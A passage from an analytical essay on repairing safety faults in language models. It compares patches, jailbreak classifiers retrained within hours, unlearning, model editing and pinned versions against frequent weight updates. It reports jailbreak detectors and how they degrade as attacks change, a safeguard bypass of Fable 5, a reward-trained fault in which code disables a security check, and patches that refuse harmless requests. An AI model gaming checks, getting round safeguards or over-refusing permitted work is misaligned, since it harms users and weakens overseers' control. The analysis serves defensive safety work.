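| Sentences with gendered words, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
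| Harmful requests obeyed, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

The prefix clearly outperformed a written instruction, but the gender result shows that a patch can hide a fault without removing its cause. Vicuna-13B stopped writing gendered words, yet its internal preference between male and female pronouns fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the reference model.

The zero for harmful requests is also hard to interpret, because Arif and colleagues do not report how often the patched models refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score zero too. They measured general knowledge only for the toxicity patches. The two Llama models lost less than a point, but Aya-23-8B fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%. For a coding assistant, those losses would outweigh the benefit of less toxic output.

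The main advantage of a patch is speed. One patch, a prefix, took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 GPU-hours to train. It reduced toxicity by 69% and added 2.5% overhead to running the model. A LoRA adapter reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73%, but added 24% overhead. A developer that gives every user the same adapter can avoid most of that overhead by merging the adapter into the model's weights in advance.

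### Classifiers that developers retrain within hours

Developers can also use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests or answers. It is usually much smaller than the main model, and they can retrain it without changing that model. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that adapt to a new jailbreak after seeing a few examples. The defences blocked many more attacks, but they generally also refused more harmless requests.

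Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports how long this kind of repair takes. A language model writes variations on a reported jailbreak, and the company trains a new classifier on them in 30 to 40 minutes. Evaluation takes another one to two hours, though deployment can add days. Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its defences. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%, but raised false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same exercise, so the test is weaker evidence about entirely new attacks.

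Classifiers need such updates because attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data from 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers then retrained it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the overall share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which matched retraining on human labels.

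The method depends on a good initial detector and on attacks changing gradually. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of labels and retrained monthly, the detector did barely better than one they never updated. They expect it to fail on entirely new attacks, and they assumed that attackers would not try to fool it. A company that relies on such a detector keeps the main model fixed but runs a small system beside it that learns in batches and can also learn from its own mistakes.

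These defences can take little enough compute to run on every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that monitors every exchange with a linear probe and uses a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second stage. The system refuses 0.05% of production queries. Fixed weights help because the developer would have to recheck the probe after every update to the main model.

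Repairing a model with a classifier can inconvenience its users, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 shows. The June export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. That period includes negotiations with the government, so it does not measure how long the repair took.

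Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, released in September. Part of that drop came from letting users search for software vulnerabilities rather than from better detection.

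### Correcting the cause

Supporters of frequent updates can object that none of these measures fixes the weights. A developer with a working update loop can change the training, as Cursor did when it corrected Composer's reward. For the security fault, the developer could penalise code that disables the check and add practice tasks in which downloads fail. The next five-hour round would start to make the right code more likely.

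A developer with a long release cycle may have to add several patches between releases, and patches can interfere with each other. Arif and colleagues first trained a prefix against toxicity, after which 43% of test prompts still got a toxic answer. They then trained the same prefix against gender bias, with old examples mixed in, and the figure rose to 58%. After a third round of training, on harmful requests, it was 85%. Concatenating separate prefixes did worse, at 93%, and averaging them gave 99%. Arif and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simple concatenation can combine patches for several risks, but their results hardly support this.

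The same results should worry supporters of frequent updates, since training on one problem after another undid earlier repairs. Frequent updates could also reinforce the unsafe code if programmers kept it because it made their downloads work. A developer with fixed models can run a small extra round of post-training as soon as it understands the fault, without waiting for the next scheduled release. After that, the main delay is testing.

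### Tracing the fault and removing it

Frequent checkpoints can make a sudden fault easier to trace. If the first of a year's 1,460 versions is sound and the last is faulty, the developer can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Eleven tests are enough to find the update that introduced the fault. The developer then has about 100,000 sessions to search, compared with 36 million after a quarterly release. By the end of the year, storing every checkpoint of a one-terabyte model would cost about $36,500 a month at the storage price used earlier.

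This search fails if the fault grew a little in every round, because no single update introduced it. It can also mislead if one poisoned batch planted a fault and a later one activated it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that harm from a model that learns during use could come from its original training, its later learning or both. It suggests requiring detailed logs of what the model learned. For the security fault, a useful log would link each checkpoint to its sessions, reward formula and test results.

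Even a developer that finds the bad update cannot simply delete it. If the fault entered 100 rounds ago, returning to the checkpoint before it would also discard everything the model has learned since. The developer could instead remove the bad sessions and repeat the 100 rounds, but this would take 67,000 GPU-hours. On a thousand GPUs, that is almost three days and costs about $268,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. The stored reactions would also no longer be on-policy.

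*Unlearning* methods try to remove particular knowledge without this retraining, for example by training the model to give wrong or empty answers on the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied such methods to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others, which it could not have worked out from the first group. This recovered 88% of the original accuracy, which showed that the methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

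*Model editing* makes a targeted change to the weights that seem to store a fact, such as a function's name. A single edit often works, but Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that long series of edits made models forget earlier edits and eventually lose general abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to remove harmful patterns from weights as reliably as one can delete a stored document. Developers can delete an adapter completely, as they can a document, but they then lose everything else it contains.

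### Why business customers want pinned versions

A company that builds software on a model may prefer a known fault to an unexpected change. If the software can only read answers in a certain format, a better model can break it by adding one sentence. Model developers therefore offer *pinned* versions, which customers can keep using after newer ones appear.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first edition, accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could tell primes from other numbers. The study also counted working code as a failure if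 the model put formatting marks around it. The critics were right that these results did not show a loss of ability, but the changes could still have broken software that relied on the old behaviour.

OpenAI has long offered dated versions of its models, such as GPT-4-0613, and Anthropic's promise to keep Fable 5 available for at least a year also lets users stay on one version. A developer that updates its model four times a day could keep one version a month available, but keeping all of them would be impractical because each would need its own GPUs, which cost about $52 an hour for a model the size of Kimi K2.

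A product can change even when its model's weights are pinned. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and when it returned, the new classifier sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a different model answered some debugging questions. But patches outside the weights can also protect customers who stay on an old version and would never receive a correction made to the new one.

### One fault, stage by stage

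The table compares two developers that discover the security fault. One releases a new model every three months, and the other updates its model every five hours.

| Stage | Fixed model | Five-hour updates |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | 3 days (assumed) | 3 days (assumed) |
| Change the instructions | Same day (documented for GPT-4o) | Same day (assumed) |
| Train and test a classifier | 1.5 to 2.7 hours, sometimes days more to deploy (documented by Anthropic) | The same, plus minutes to recheck any probe (assumed) |
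| Find the cause | 2 weeks (assumed) | 1 day, if one update introduced it (assumed) |
| Train a correction | 2 days for an extra round, or up to 3 months for the next release (assumed) | 5 hours per round (documented by Cursor), three rounds (assumed) |
| Test it thoroughly | 3 weeks (assumed) | 3 weeks (assumed) |

Both developers can block the fault in the first week. The one with frequent updates can also correct the cause by about the fifth day, while the other might need three months if it waited for its next release. But if both test thoroughly, the developer with frequent updates has a confirmed repair after about 26 days, and the other could have one after about 40 by making an extra release. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from assuming that frequent checkpoints make the cause easier to find. The developer with frequent updates would also have to pause them during the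 tests.

On these figures, a fixed model is easier to keep stable and to protect with removable patches, while a frequently updated model is easier to correct if the fault appeared suddenly and the developer kept good records. If the fault grew slowly, correcting the frequently updated model could easily take longer than correcting the fixed one.

### What incident data would settle the question

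Developers of both kinds of model would have to publish the same dates for each serious fault: when it first appeared in users' conversations, when they noticed it, when they blocked it with a temporary patch, when they found the cause and when a corrected model passed its tests. They would also need to report whether the fault returned within, say, 90 days, which other abilities got worse and how many harmless requests the patch refused. Without the number of refusals, a developer whose patch blocked many harmless requests could appear to repair faults quickly.

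Such records could be used to check a forecast from Anthropic's 2025 report. Anthropic expected that publicly known jailbreaks that worked well across its most dangerous category of questions would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Publishing the actual number of days would show whether its quickly retrained classifiers keep up with attackers.

Real incidents differ too much to compare by averages, because a developer may find obvious faults quickly and miss the difficult ones. Researchers could instead plant the same harmless faults in isolated copies of both kinds of system, some in a single update and others spread over hundreds, and ask repair teams to find them without telling them where to look. If the teams with frequent checkpoints found even the gradual faults sooner, and their corrections lasted, fast updates would make repair easier. If they found only the sudden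 ones, developers would have good reason to keep the weights fixed between releases and rely on patches in the meantime.
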